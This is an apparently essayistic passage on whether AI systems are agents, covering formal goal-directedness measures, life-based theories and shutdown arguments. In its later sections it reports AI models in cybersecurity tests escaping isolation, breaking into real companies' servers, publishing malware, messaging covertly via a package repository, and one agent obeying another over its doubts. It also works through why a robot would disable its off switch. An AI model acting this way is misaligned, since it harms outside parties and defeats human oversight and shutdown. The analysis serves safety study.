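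Richens and Everitt proved a theorem about agents that know which of many possible changes to their environment is in force and do nearly as well as possible under each. An experimenter can use such an agent's choices to reconstruct an approximately correct causal model of everything that affects its score. For example, the agent might have to choose between two treatments when a hidden condition determines which one works. The experimenter gradually makes the condition more likely and notes the probability at which the agent switches treatments. The agent is indifferent between the treatments at that probability, so the experimenter can infer what effects it expects them to have. Repeating this procedure recovers the rest of the model.

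That theorem does not cover decisions that change the environment the score depends on. A companion result by Richens, Everitt and Abel covers goals that take many steps, and shows that the error in the extracted model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for goals with n sequential sub-goals. *Math for AI safety* cautions that the first theorem does not establish how the agent represents the model internally, or whether it does so at all. The first theorem supports the conditional claim that a machine good enough at reaching its goals across many conditions must behave as if it had an accurate picture of its surroundings.

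### A test by changing what actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions influenced the world differently.

They illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. Trying to go right gets the cheese 70% of the time, and trying to go left gets it 30% of the time. The experimenter then makes the ice worse, so that the mouse slips the wrong way with probability 0.75, and gives it enough trials to learn this. Trying to go left now gets the cheese 70% of the time. If the mouse switches to trying to go left, its movement was a decision, because it depended on what the movement would achieve.

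The test can also identify the goal. The mouse could be responding to changes in the ice because it wants to be on a certain square for its own sake, or because being there gets it cheese. To find out which, the experimenter gives it the same amount of cheese wherever it stands. If it then stops responding to the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.

The test excludes accidents that look like design. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not have been bigger if the pipe had been wider. By contrast, a burglar whose key no longer opens the door will try something else.

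The test generally excludes many trained AI systems. Developers often freeze a system's policy after training, so the policy stays the same even if its actions later begin to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not generally count the trained system as an agent. They count the training process, because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment. They treat thermostats the same way, because the designers would have built a different device for a different heater. They argue that a search for goal-directed behaviour should often include the process that created the system.

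That reasonably explains where the steering came from, but a frozen system can do harm long after its training ends. Language-model agents also blur the distinction. If an error message shows that a command no longer works, the AI system that writes software tries another, even though its weights (the numbers set during training) remain fixed. One could call this a new policy, or one unchanged policy that takes error messages into account. The behaviour adapts under either description, which is what matters for safety.

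An example about recommendation systems shows the test's practical value. Researchers worried that a system rewarded for clicks might push users towards extreme opinions, because such users are easier to predict. Some had proposed rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, and concluded that it would then have no incentive to change anyone's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from past users' behaviour. If people had reacted differently to recommendations, the model would have been different, and so would the system's policy. The system is therefore adapting to how people's opinions change, which the earlier diagram of the system did not show.

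### A score for how well a goal predicts behaviour

Kenton and colleagues' test gives a yes-or-no result. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues instead proposed a score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which builds on Dennett's intentional stance.

Imagine a forecaster who has to predict what a system will do from a supposed goal and from how successful the system usually is at it. The goal takes the form of a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Many patterns of behaviour would produce the same level of success, and the forecaster assumes the most random of them, so as not to build in anything that the goal does not explain. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name.) The score is how much better this forecast does, on average, than one that gives every action the same chance:

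```
MEG = average of [log(forecast probability of the action taken)
                  − log(1 ÷ number of possible actions)],
      using whichever level of success gives the best forecast
```

Suppose a mouse can see cheese behind one of four doors and goes to that door 70% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other three. The best forecast gives the right door a probability of 0.7 and each wrong door 0.1, while blind guessing gives every door 0.25. The forecaster scores log2(0.7 ÷ 0.25), or 1.485 bits, better than a blind guesser when the mouse chooses correctly, and log2(0.25 ÷ 0.1), or 1.322 bits, worse when it chooses wrongly. The forecaster's average advantage is 0.7 × 1.485 − 0.3 × 1.322 = 0.64 bits.

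| Mouse's behaviour | Chooses the right door | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a door at random | 25% | 0 bits |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 70% | 0.64 bits |
| Always avoids the cheese, otherwise random | 0% | 0.42 bits |
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 2 bits |

The maximum score is the logarithm of the number of actions, which is 2 bits for four doors. MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms in a similar case with two directions, where a mouse that heads for the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 out of a possible 0.69. A mouse that avoids the cheese also gets a positive score, because avoidance is also unlikely to be an accident. They note that one could give such behaviour a negative score instead.

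This score handles luck better than Yudkowsky's count. A mouse that guesses will find the cheese a quarter of the time, and each success counts as 2 bits of optimization power on Yudkowsky's measure, but the mouse's goal-directedness score is zero. The score is also unaffected by regularities unrelated to the goal. If the 70% mouse went to the same wrong door every time it made a mistake, it would be easier to predict, but its score would still be 0.64.

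When the goal is unknown, an analyst can test a family of utility functions and keep the highest score. However, any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a stone that stays put maximizes one that rewards staying put. MacDermott and colleagues therefore recommend choosing utility functions over the results of actions, not the actions themselves. This restriction matters for language models because any system whose output is fully determined by its input gets the maximum score when the utility function rewards exactly that output. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system always scores zero for a goal it cannot affect.

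In a small test, MacDermott and colleagues applied the measure to a simulated agent that crosses a grid beside a cliff while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they made its moves more random, the score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score for reaching the goal also fell, because more ways of behaving now succeeded and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing the goal. The score over all candidate goals stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so behaved as if those in particular were its goal.

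Calculating the score requires running other policies in the same environment, which is feasible on a grid but may be impossible for a deployed system. The score also depends on the situations in which the system is observed. MacDermott and colleagues treat a low score as a lack of evidence, not as evidence that the system has no goal. This limit matters for safety tests because a machine might be pursuing a goal that nobody thought to measure.

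### Measurements on language-model agents

Behaviour alone also leaves it unclear why an agent misses its target. The agent may not be pursuing the target, or it may be mistaken about where the target is. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations by examining a model's internal activity as well as its moves. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, move through grids to a goal square one step at a time, and gave it the whole grid as text at each step. They tested five grid sizes and six wall densities, with ten random grids for each combination and ten attempts at each grid.

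The model chose a best possible move 97.3% of the time on 7-by-7 grids and 78.7% of the time on 15-by-15 grids. It made no mistakes on grids without inner walls and was right 66.6% of the time in full mazes. Rotating the grids, mirroring them, or swapping the start and goal made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal on every attempt.

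Then Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. They conjecture that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, its targets came from training as well as from the prompt. A detour to a useless key is harmless, but a system that can acquire one target in training may acquire others that matter more.

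A small neural network, called a probe, learned to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Using activity from before the model had reasoned about its move, the probe identified about 75% of the squares correctly. It located the model and the goal to within about two squares on average, but it was poor at finding walls. On the reconstructed grid, 82.5% of the model's moves were the best possible. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% on average were correct on the reconstructed one.

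Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The evidence supports this conclusion, but less strongly than the figure suggests. On an open grid, two of the four moves are often equally good, so some mistakes would match a wrong map by chance. The reconstructed map also predicted the model's moves less well overall than the real grid did, perhaps because the probe had to pick a single square for the goal where the model's own information was vague.

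Another probe tested whether the model's activity encoded plans. After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted its next move correctly 66.5% of the time, against 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, the probe predicted all of the next five moves correctly only 7.3% of the time, though guessing would do so about 0.1% of the time. The model's activity thus contained some information about its future moves. It is less clear whether the model used that information in the form the probes found. When Arghal and colleagues altered the activity in a single layer at the points where they had read the map, the model's choices did not change. The choices changed only when they altered all the layers at once, at certain other points in the text.

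Grids are small and simple, and the harm that worries safety writers would involve much longer efforts. METR's time horizon comes closest to measuring sustained pursuit. In January, METR (2026) revised its estimates with an updated pool of tasks and found that the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024, rather than every 109 days as it had estimated earlier. The revision lowered the figures for two versions of OpenAI's older model GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the figure for the newer GPT-5 by 55%, so a model's horizon depends considerably on which tasks METR includes. *Math for AI safety* put the horizon for May at about sixteen hours.

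A long task gives a system many chances to go wrong, so finishing one usually involves noticing errors and recovering from them, much as Flint's definition requires. But the time horizon measures success, which depends on knowledge and skill as well as persistence. A model may pursue a task steadily and still fail because it does not know enough chemistry. Measured success also depends on the scoring method, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mentions follow-up work in which performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. METR does not give a horizon for 99% reliability because that would take many more tasks. The figures are good evidence that AI systems can keep working towards a target through many steps, but much weaker evidence about how a system would respond if someone tried to stop it.

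### Whether the goal is only in the observer's description

All these measurements require the analyst to first decide what counts as an outcome, which variables to include and which goals to try. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property the system has by itself.

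One of their arguments concerns how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger, and its run across the grid is consistent with all three. Competition between two mice for the cheese adds a further difficulty, because the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. They also object to MacDermott and colleagues' treatment of a grid that contains no cheese. The mouse scores zero there, but so would any other behaviour, which makes zero the highest possible score as well. This objection is the weakest, since a measure of evidence should be zero when the situation provides none.

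Looking inside the system may not settle the matter. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this to show that networks can realize the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognize it. But their result concerns raw weights, and Arghal and colleagues recovered the goal's rough location from a model's activity while it worked. This is less than discovering an unknown goal, but it shows that internal evidence can bear on the question.

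Defenders of formal measures acknowledge some of their limits. Kenton and colleagues say that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the model includes. If an analyst leaves out the real goal, the test will label one of the steps leading to it as the goal instead. *Math for AI safety* notes that the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of goals and beliefs about the world. A person who walks away from a bakery may not want bread, or may want it but believe the bakery is closed.

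A goal attribution can depend on a frame without being arbitrary, however. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, and a moving lorry is still dangerous to a pedestrian. Once an analyst has chosen the variables, the system's behaviour determines the result. The analyst can observe whether the mouse changes direction when the ice changes, and will make wrong predictions after attributing the wrong goal to it. Safety work also gives analysts a reason to choose some variables over others, because people care about them. In one of Rajcic and Søgaard's own examples, a language model blocks administrators' access to a server. The administrators can test whether it adapts to keep them out without deciding how finely to describe its goal.

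The objection still applies to predictions about new situations. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that goes for anything yellow will behave alike until someone puts yellow soap in the maze. Varying the conditions helps, so tests that intervene are better here than scores that only record a system's usual behaviour, but nobody can try every condition in advance. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend simulating groups of agents in realistic surroundings and watching for features such as persistence, though simulations also depend on a frame, because someone has to decide what to simulate. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that existing measures may be useful if their users state the assumptions, which in practice is close to the position of Kenton and colleagues.

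Life-based theorists have a deeper reason to object to observers' descriptions, because they want norms that belong to the system regardless of who is observing it. Barandiaran and colleagues acknowledged, however, that their own definition of action also depends partly on the modeller. An optimization-based criterion does not supply such norms, so it cannot establish that anything is at stake for the mouse. The hospital's technicians need only predictions good enough to act on, and a description that depends on their interests can provide those.

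None of these measures includes survival. If the square-root program deleted itself after printing its answer, it would still have had the same target and basin of attraction while it ran. A starving mouse and a robot that gets nothing from cheese score the same 0.64 bits if they choose the same doors. Survival can still be the target, as it arguably is for a bacterium, or a means to another target, since a system cannot finish its task while it is switched off.

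## Whether life-based tests exclude dangerous AI systems

Measures of optimization don't include survival, so a language model can score highly on them. Under a life-based criterion, the same model is not an agent. Barandiaran and Almendros argue for this conclusion in detail. They explain how language models work, then apply the three conditions for agency from 2009: individuality, normativity and interactional asymmetry.

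A language model takes in text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. None of this changes the model's weights, so the text is the only trace of the work. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the model to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs he leaves for himself.

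They acknowledge that some philosophers would call such a system an agent. If thinking consists of drawing the right inferences from information, then a model that reads a forecast of rain and recommends an umbrella is already thinking. They object that not every output of a system is an action. For example, a person acts when reaching for a bicycle, but not when the wind pushes them towards it.

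### Why a language model fails the conditions

To meet the individuality condition, a system must produce itself or at least sustain itself. Language models do neither, because people build and maintain them. Barandiaran and Almendros add that it is hard to say whether the individual would be the text, the fixed operations that transform the text, or the hardware. The operations stay the same whatever they transform, and the hardware stays the same whether or not it is running a model. None of these candidates would fall apart if the model stopped answering, whereas a cell falls apart when its metabolism stops.

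The normativity condition requires the system to be at risk and to regulate itself accordingly. A language model's developers choose the measure of error that its training reduces, and a wrong answer does not threaten the model's existence. Barandiaran and Almendros also note that a model may continue past a mistake that it can identify as soon as a user asks about it, and they take this as a sign that it has no concern of its own for getting things right. Its text seems purposeful because it learned from the writing of people who had purposes.

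The argument from behaviour is weaker now that AI coding systems read error messages and correct their code without a user's prompting. It was never the best argument, because a system could correct every mistake it made and still have nothing at stake. The case against normativity in AI systems therefore has to rest on their lack of precariousness.

It is less clear whether language models meet the asymmetry condition. A prompt sets the model going, and Barandiaran and Almendros liken what follows to something rolling downhill. However, each word the model produces becomes part of its next input, so its own output partly determines what it does next.

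Engineers turn a model into what the industry calls an agent by giving it external memory, having it divide tasks into steps and check its own results, and connecting it to other models or to tools such as a web browser. These additions make what happens next depend more on the system and less on the user, which is what asymmetry requires. But the steps still serve a task that somebody assigned, and the system checks its results against that task. Its existence does not depend on the outcome, so it still fails the other two conditions.

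Memory could be an exception under the wider version of the life-based criterion, which allows precarious habits to form an agent. Suppose a system's notes faded unless it used them, and the notes kept leading it back to situations where it would use them. The notes and the behaviour would then sustain each other, much like the habits of Egbert's simulated robot. An ordinary memory file lasts whether or not anything reads it, so it does not depend on the system's behaviour in this way.

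### Operations instead of actions

Barandiaran and Almendros call language models automata rather than agents. Automata carry out operations, which are sequences of events that an observer can interpret as a means to some end state. An action, by contrast, gets its purpose from the agent that performs it. They use "task" for anything that a machine can do as an operation and a person can do as an action, such as summarizing a report. An automaton can carry out long sequences of operations without help, but it cannot define its own identity or norms.

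A language model is an unusual automaton because people can command it in ordinary language. It can also issue commands to itself and to other programs, and partly check whether the results match what the user asked for. Barandiaran and Almendros say that if "autonomous agent" means only an automatic system that is good at sequences of tasks, language models with the right additions may already qualify.

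They leave open whether a machine could complete long tasks efficiently without genuine agency. In a conversation, a person can catch the model's mistakes, but without one, mistakes accumulate. They imagine a cake recipe that a system designs and follows with 98% accuracy, and that still ends with eggshells in the mixture and the cake in the fridge. The arithmetic is discouraging if a single mistake ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time, and 200 steps less than 2% of the time:

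```
0.98^50  ≈ 0.36
0.98^200 ≈ 0.018
```

This calculation assumes that the system never corrects a mistake. A system that detects and fixes most of its errors can complete much longer tasks at the same error rate per step, and the definition of an automaton doesn't rule out such correction.

### What organisms have that algorithms lack

Jaeger contrasts organisms, which manufacture themselves, with algorithms, which do not and which always act on somebody's behalf. The enzymes in a cell, for instance, collectively produce one another through their roles in metabolism and in switching genes on and off. Jaeger accepts that programmers can simulate self-production, but expects any such simulation to be incomplete.

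Jaeger's next contrast between living things and computers is embodiment. Engineers design computers so that the same hardware can run many different programs. A cell has no such separation of software from hardware. Enzymes read the genes, and the genes specify those same enzymes, which work only after folding into the right shape. The folding depends on chemical conditions that the whole cell maintains and that no gene encodes. He argues that putting a program in a robot does not remove this difference, because the program still runs on an ordinary computer.

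Jaeger's remaining contrast, taken from Leonard Savage's work in the 1950s, is between small and large worlds. In a small world, such as a game of chess, everything is explicit and well defined. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and often misleading, and an organism must first work out what its problem is. Jaeger holds that an algorithm cannot leave the small world of its instructions and data, so he expects it to fail at ill-defined problems.

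In *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* (2025), Soto and Sonnenschein add that organisms depend on their history and their materials. Every organism comes from an earlier organism, unlike a flame, which can start afresh. An organism's functions are also inseparable from its particular molecules, whereas a hammer can be made of many materials. They conclude that only cells can show minimal agency, and that a machine's apparent agency belongs to the people who made it. They also ask whether an AI system or its creator would judge if the system's action had succeeded.

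People build the machine and usually choose its task, but they do not necessarily choose the steps it takes and may be unable to predict them. The idea of borrowed agency explains where the machine's goal came from, but not why the machine did one thing rather than another.

### Three conclusions from one definition

If life-based theorists are right about all these differences, and "agent" means a system that precariously maintains itself, then present AI systems are not agents. It does not follow that AI systems cannot become very capable or that they are not dangerous by themselves, because the definition covers neither ability nor harm.

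Soto and Sonnenschein deny that viruses are agents, because a virus has no working organization of its own and needs a host cell to replicate. Viruses are still dangerous, so failing a life-based test of agency does not show that something is harmless. A defender of such tests could answer that a virus, like a flood, does damage without steering around the obstacles people put in its path. AI systems are a better test case because they do find ways around obstacles, and in 2026 several of them did so outside the computers on which their developers were testing them.

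### Models that left their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were working on very difficult cybersecurity exercises. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and some may have had no known solution. Many copies of the models kept trying anyway. They got past the controls that were supposed to isolate them, left messages for one another in a system built for another purpose, and searched other companies' computers for answers. Axios wrote in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, and that Meta had also reported break-ins by its models during testing.

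Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes models that had to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's computer. Anthropic had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. They broke into the systems of three real organizations. One model published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January, and reported that the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

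These events count against the claim that such systems cannot become very capable, though more strongly against some versions of it than others. Jaeger requires seven abilities for general intelligence: reasoning, solving problems, learning, using common sense, setting one's own goals, handling ambiguous situations, and creating new representations of what one knows. Since he holds that only living things set their own goals, no algorithm could be generally intelligent in his sense. That part of his conclusion follows from his definitions and doesn't limit what algorithms can achieve. He accepts that they may outperform people at particular tasks.

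His prediction can fail on common sense, ambiguity and new representations, where he saw very little progress in the 70 years after researchers first set the goal of machine intelligence. The break-ins test this part of his argument better than METR's well-specified tasks do. The exercises had definite goals, but nobody had specified a set of permitted actions for the real internet. When one way of registering an account it needed failed, Anthropic's model tried others until one worked. OpenAI's models used a software package repository as a message board and began to divide up the work.

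Jaeger could still point out that the models were bad at judging what was relevant. One of Anthropic's models took the year 2026 on the systems it reached as evidence that somebody had staged them. This gross misunderstanding fits his view that algorithms struggle outside a small world. But the model was still capable enough to do harm by getting into a real company's systems, and it would have done less damage if it had understood that they were real.

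The evidence extends beyond cybersecurity. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research and development. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but a system that may be approaching the ability to automate research is hard to reconcile with the claim that non-living machines have very limited capabilities.

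### Harm without a goal of its own

The incidents are a more direct test of whether AI systems can be dangerous by themselves. In its four cases, Anthropic found no evidence that a model was pursuing any goal beyond its assigned exercise, coordinating with other models or trying to evade oversight. A life-based theorist would have predicted that the models would have no independent goals, but they still entered other people's systems, so a machine does not need a goal of its own to do harm.

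A defender could reply that the models were not acting by themselves. People had told them to attack a computer, run them without the usual safeguards, and in Anthropic's cases left a connection open by mistake. These facts make the incidents weaker evidence about ordinary use. Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for a cyberattack. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product.

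But a person who fires a gun chooses where to point it, and nobody chose these victims. The testers gave the models a fictional target, and the models found real ones. OpenAI describes its agents as able to "take dangerous actions that no human directed". The internet connection was not accidental in every case, either. Anthropic reports that in a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave an Anthropic model internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions there.

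Anthropic's researchers learned more by examining how the models pursued their goals. They restarted runs partway through and changed the evidence the model saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, it went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious software, mostly continued when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. These results are directly relevant to which safeguards would work, and the researchers could get them without deciding whether anything was at stake for the model.

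An internal research model stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. When the researchers reran it from intermediate points in that run, it usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

### What defenders of the life-based view can answer

Many life-based theorists never meant the word "agent" to identify dangerous systems. This is a good defence of the 2009 definition, and of Barandiaran and Almendros, who criticize people for dismissing the risks of language models on the ground that the models lack real intelligence. Barandiaran and Almendros describe a danger that comes precisely from a machine's lack of norms. Rulers and employers have always depended on people who might refuse an order, and language automata could let them do without those people. A theorist can therefore deny that a machine is an agent and still fear what it could do.

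This defence does not apply to Jaeger, who does draw a conclusion about risk, and it does not fully apply to Soto and Sonnenschein. They support regulating AI whether or not machines can be agents, but they expect any harmful consequences to be "totally attributable to human agency".

That phrase raises the moral objection that calling a tool an agent lets the people behind it escape blame. The worry is reasonable, because rogue agents make a better story than a company that missed warnings, and readers who remember only what the "swarm" did will overlook the managers who could have stopped it. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams had seen both the message board and forbidden internet access in late May, weeks before the break-in.

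Van Lier's *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* borrows Sven Nyholm's idea of collaborative agency, in which a machine acts as part of a larger agent under human authority. For example, a user and a language model write a text together, with the user choosing the prompts and correcting the results. The idea works well while somebody is supervising, but it fits the break-ins poorly, because neither the testers nor the two affected organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the intrusions at the time.

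Attributing everything to people can also hide a fault in the AI system. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, saying that the models had received false information about their situation. After a closer investigation, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and had been willing to risk harm to complete the exercise. Fixing the internet connection would have left both problems in place. Investigators can hold a company responsible for an AI system and still look for the causes of harm within the system.

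Another defence is that a system without norms of its own cannot set new goals, so people can keep it safe by controlling the goals they give it. Barandiaran and Almendros suggest that the lack of genuine agency might be a safety feature, because a system that made its own norms could accept people's commands but could also revolt. That danger is real, and present systems may not pose it. But the models in Anthropic's incidents stuck to their assignments, so the absence of revolt would not have prevented those incidents.

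The defence also treats "setting a new goal" as a single ability. A system can acquire new goals as steps towards an old one, and these may cause the damage. Some of OpenAI's agents stopped working on their own exercises and began to collect access and passwords that might help the group. Others took up goals that other agents had given them. One agent paused because it recognized that an attack on Hugging Face was unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent posted a message telling it to. Jaeger could say that all these goals came ultimately from the exercises that people had set. That may be right, but those people did not control what the goals became. Not every agent joined in, and some refused on ethical grounds, which also shows that the assigned exercise alone is a poor predictor of what a system will do. This leaves open whether the goals a machine acquires would include its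 own survival.

### Two concepts under two names

If life-based theorists and safety writers mean different things by "agent", they could use different words. Jaeger wants AI researchers to write "algorithm" instead of "AI agent". This would avoid implying that the systems are alive, but a program that sorts a list of names is also an algorithm, and safety work needs to distinguish such programs from goal-directed systems. "Automaton" is better but still too broad, since it covers both a washing machine and a system that responds to a locked door by looking for another way in. Safety writers' term should refer to systems that reliably steer towards a target, and give some indication of how many obstacles a system can overcome.

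It would also have to be possible for both words to apply to the same system. Barandiaran and Almendros use a table that assigns operations and automata to machines, actions and agents to human beings, and tasks and goals to both. The shared terms are useful, but the other columns can lead readers to assume that everything belongs on one side or the other, when human beings fit both descriptions. Barandiaran and Almendros also leave open the possibility that digital systems will one day be genuine agents, and such systems would still be able to carry out tasks.

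Van Lier takes a middle position and wants a single, demanding concept of agency that machines could in principle satisfy. Van Lier objects to the philosopher Luciano Floridi's broad definition because it counts anything that initiates a change in its environment, including people and earthquakes. Calling something an agent would then explain no more than calling it a cause. Van Lier reserves the term for systems that things can be "up to", a phrase from the philosopher Helen Steward. For example, a hungry animal has to eat, but when it eats and which route it takes to the food are up to the animal.

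Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, turn this idea into a test that requires neither life nor consciousness. An agent's actions must depend on its environment, its repertoire of possible actions, and what it has learned as an individual. Its actions must also change all three, and it must be able to form new goals while pursuing its original ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then try to crack open other things.

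Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil find parts of such an agent in two existing systems. In a simulated town built by Park and colleagues, characters run by a language model remember what happens to them and use those memories to make plans. The researchers prompted one character to organize a Valentine's party, and some of the characters who heard about it changed their plans for the day. These characters meet the test inside the simulation. Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments, can affect the real world, but its memory resets after each experiment and it has a fixed set of four tools. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggest that a system with lasting individual memory and tools it could extend should count as a potential agent.

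Their test gives different answers from both other accounts. They regard single-celled organisms as self-regulating but not as agents, because a cell's responses seem to depend on its kind rather than its individual experience.

| Case | Life-based criterion | Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's test | Steers towards a target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Agent | Not an agent | Yes, within a narrow range |
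| Cat | Agent | Agent | Yes |
| AI system whose memory resets after each job | Not an agent | Not an agent | Yes |
| AI system with lasting memory and tools it can extend | Not an agent | Potentially an agent | Yes |

This account has advantages over a test for life as a theory of what makes behaviour an individual's own. It can recognize a machine that develops through experience, and it requires more than success at a task. But it misses much the same dangerous systems as the life-based test does. A system that forgets everything after a single run can do serious harm during that run, and Anthropic's incidents took place within separate runs.

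The advice that van Lier and Muñoz-Gil attach to their classification is also doubtful. They write that people could trust language models to act on their own if the models were agents like us, and that systems with merely agent-like qualities still need fail-safes. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude nearly the opposite, that genuine agents would be the most dangerous assistants because they might revolt. Human beings are agents on every one of these accounts, yet they are still subject to safeguards, such as bank rules against one employee opening the vault alone. Both pairs rely on assumptions about motives and reliability that are not part of their definitions of agency.

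It therefore makes sense to use two names, as long as neither implies a judgement about safety or blame. "Autonomous agent" could keep its life-based meaning for biologists who study what makes an outcome good or bad for a cell, while safety writers could describe a machine by what it steers towards and how well it copes with obstacles. But companies already sell "AI agents" and are unlikely to rename them. Writers who need the word "agent" can at least say which meaning they intend, and they still need separate evidence for any claim about what the system can do or who should be responsible for it.

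## Whether a system with no need to survive would still protect itself

Present AI systems do not have to keep themselves in existence, because people do it for them. *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 *Scientific American* article by Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador, argues that they have no reason to resist shutdown either. On its account, animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, and intelligence evolved as one more way of surviving and reproducing. AI systems never went through natural selection, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun and Zador thought a drive to dominate was no more likely to appear, because it seems to go with testosterone more than with intelligence. Orangutans, for example, are highly intelligent and live mostly alone, and female Asian elephants cooperate without clear hierarchies.

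The opposing argument is that a system with no survival instinct would still protect itself, because it has to keep operating to achieve its goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's version is that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) traces the argument to a 2008 paper in which Steve Omohundro reasoned from microeconomics that a system with a goal would try to become more efficient, keep the goal from changing, gain resources and avoid shutdown. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later generalized this as "instrumental convergence", the claim that a few things are useful for achieving almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Continuing to operate is the most obvious of these.

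Bostrom held that intelligence and final goals are largely independent, which is close to LeCun and Zador's point that intelligence does not supply a goal. They disagree about what happens once a system has a goal. Evolution explains why animals want to live, but that does not rule out other reasons a system might protect itself.

### The coffee robot as a calculation

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the Facebook comments in which Russell and several other researchers argued with LeCun after he shared the article. Russell described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is some chance, "however small", that a person will switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said that the best plan necessarily includes pressing the button, and called this a simple mathematical observation.

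A slightly milder version is easy to check. Suppose the coffee is worth 1 and is n steps away. If the robot goes straight for it, there is a chance q that somebody switches the robot off first. Alternatively, the robot can spend one extra step preventing shutdown, and then it is certain to get the coffee. The discount factor g is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay:

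```
go straight:      (1 − q) × g^n
prevent first:    g^(n+1)

prevention pays when  g > 1 − q
```

Both plans include the same delay of n steps, so we can leave it out. If q is 0.01, going straight is worth 0.99. Preventing shutdown is worth 0.999 to a patient robot with g at 0.999, so that robot prevents it. Prevention is worth only 0.98 to a robot with g at 0.98, so that robot does better to go straight and risk shutdown.

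Russell's "however small" is therefore right only if delay makes no difference to the robot's objective. Otherwise, some risks of shutdown are too small to be worth acting on. At g = 0.999, these are the risks below one in a thousand.

Zador questioned whether switching off the human was the best plan, since people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. The calculation can also include these risks. If interfering brings a 2% chance of losing the coffee and leaving the switch alone brings only a 1% chance, interfering is a mistake even for a perfectly patient robot. Russell replied that his problem contained no such risk. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it leaves open how many real situations resemble the problem. Zador added that an all-powerful robot would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot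 nobody can switch off is one of the things safety researchers are trying to avoid.

### Whether a penalty would be enough

LeCun mainly replied that designers would add safeguards to the objective, and he compared leaving them out to building cars without brakes. He is right about the coffee problem. Without discounting, preventing shutdown raises the robot's expected reward from 0.99 to 1, so any penalty above 0.01 for doing so reverses the choice. A penalty above 1 would work whatever the chance of shutdown, because the coffee is worth at most 1.

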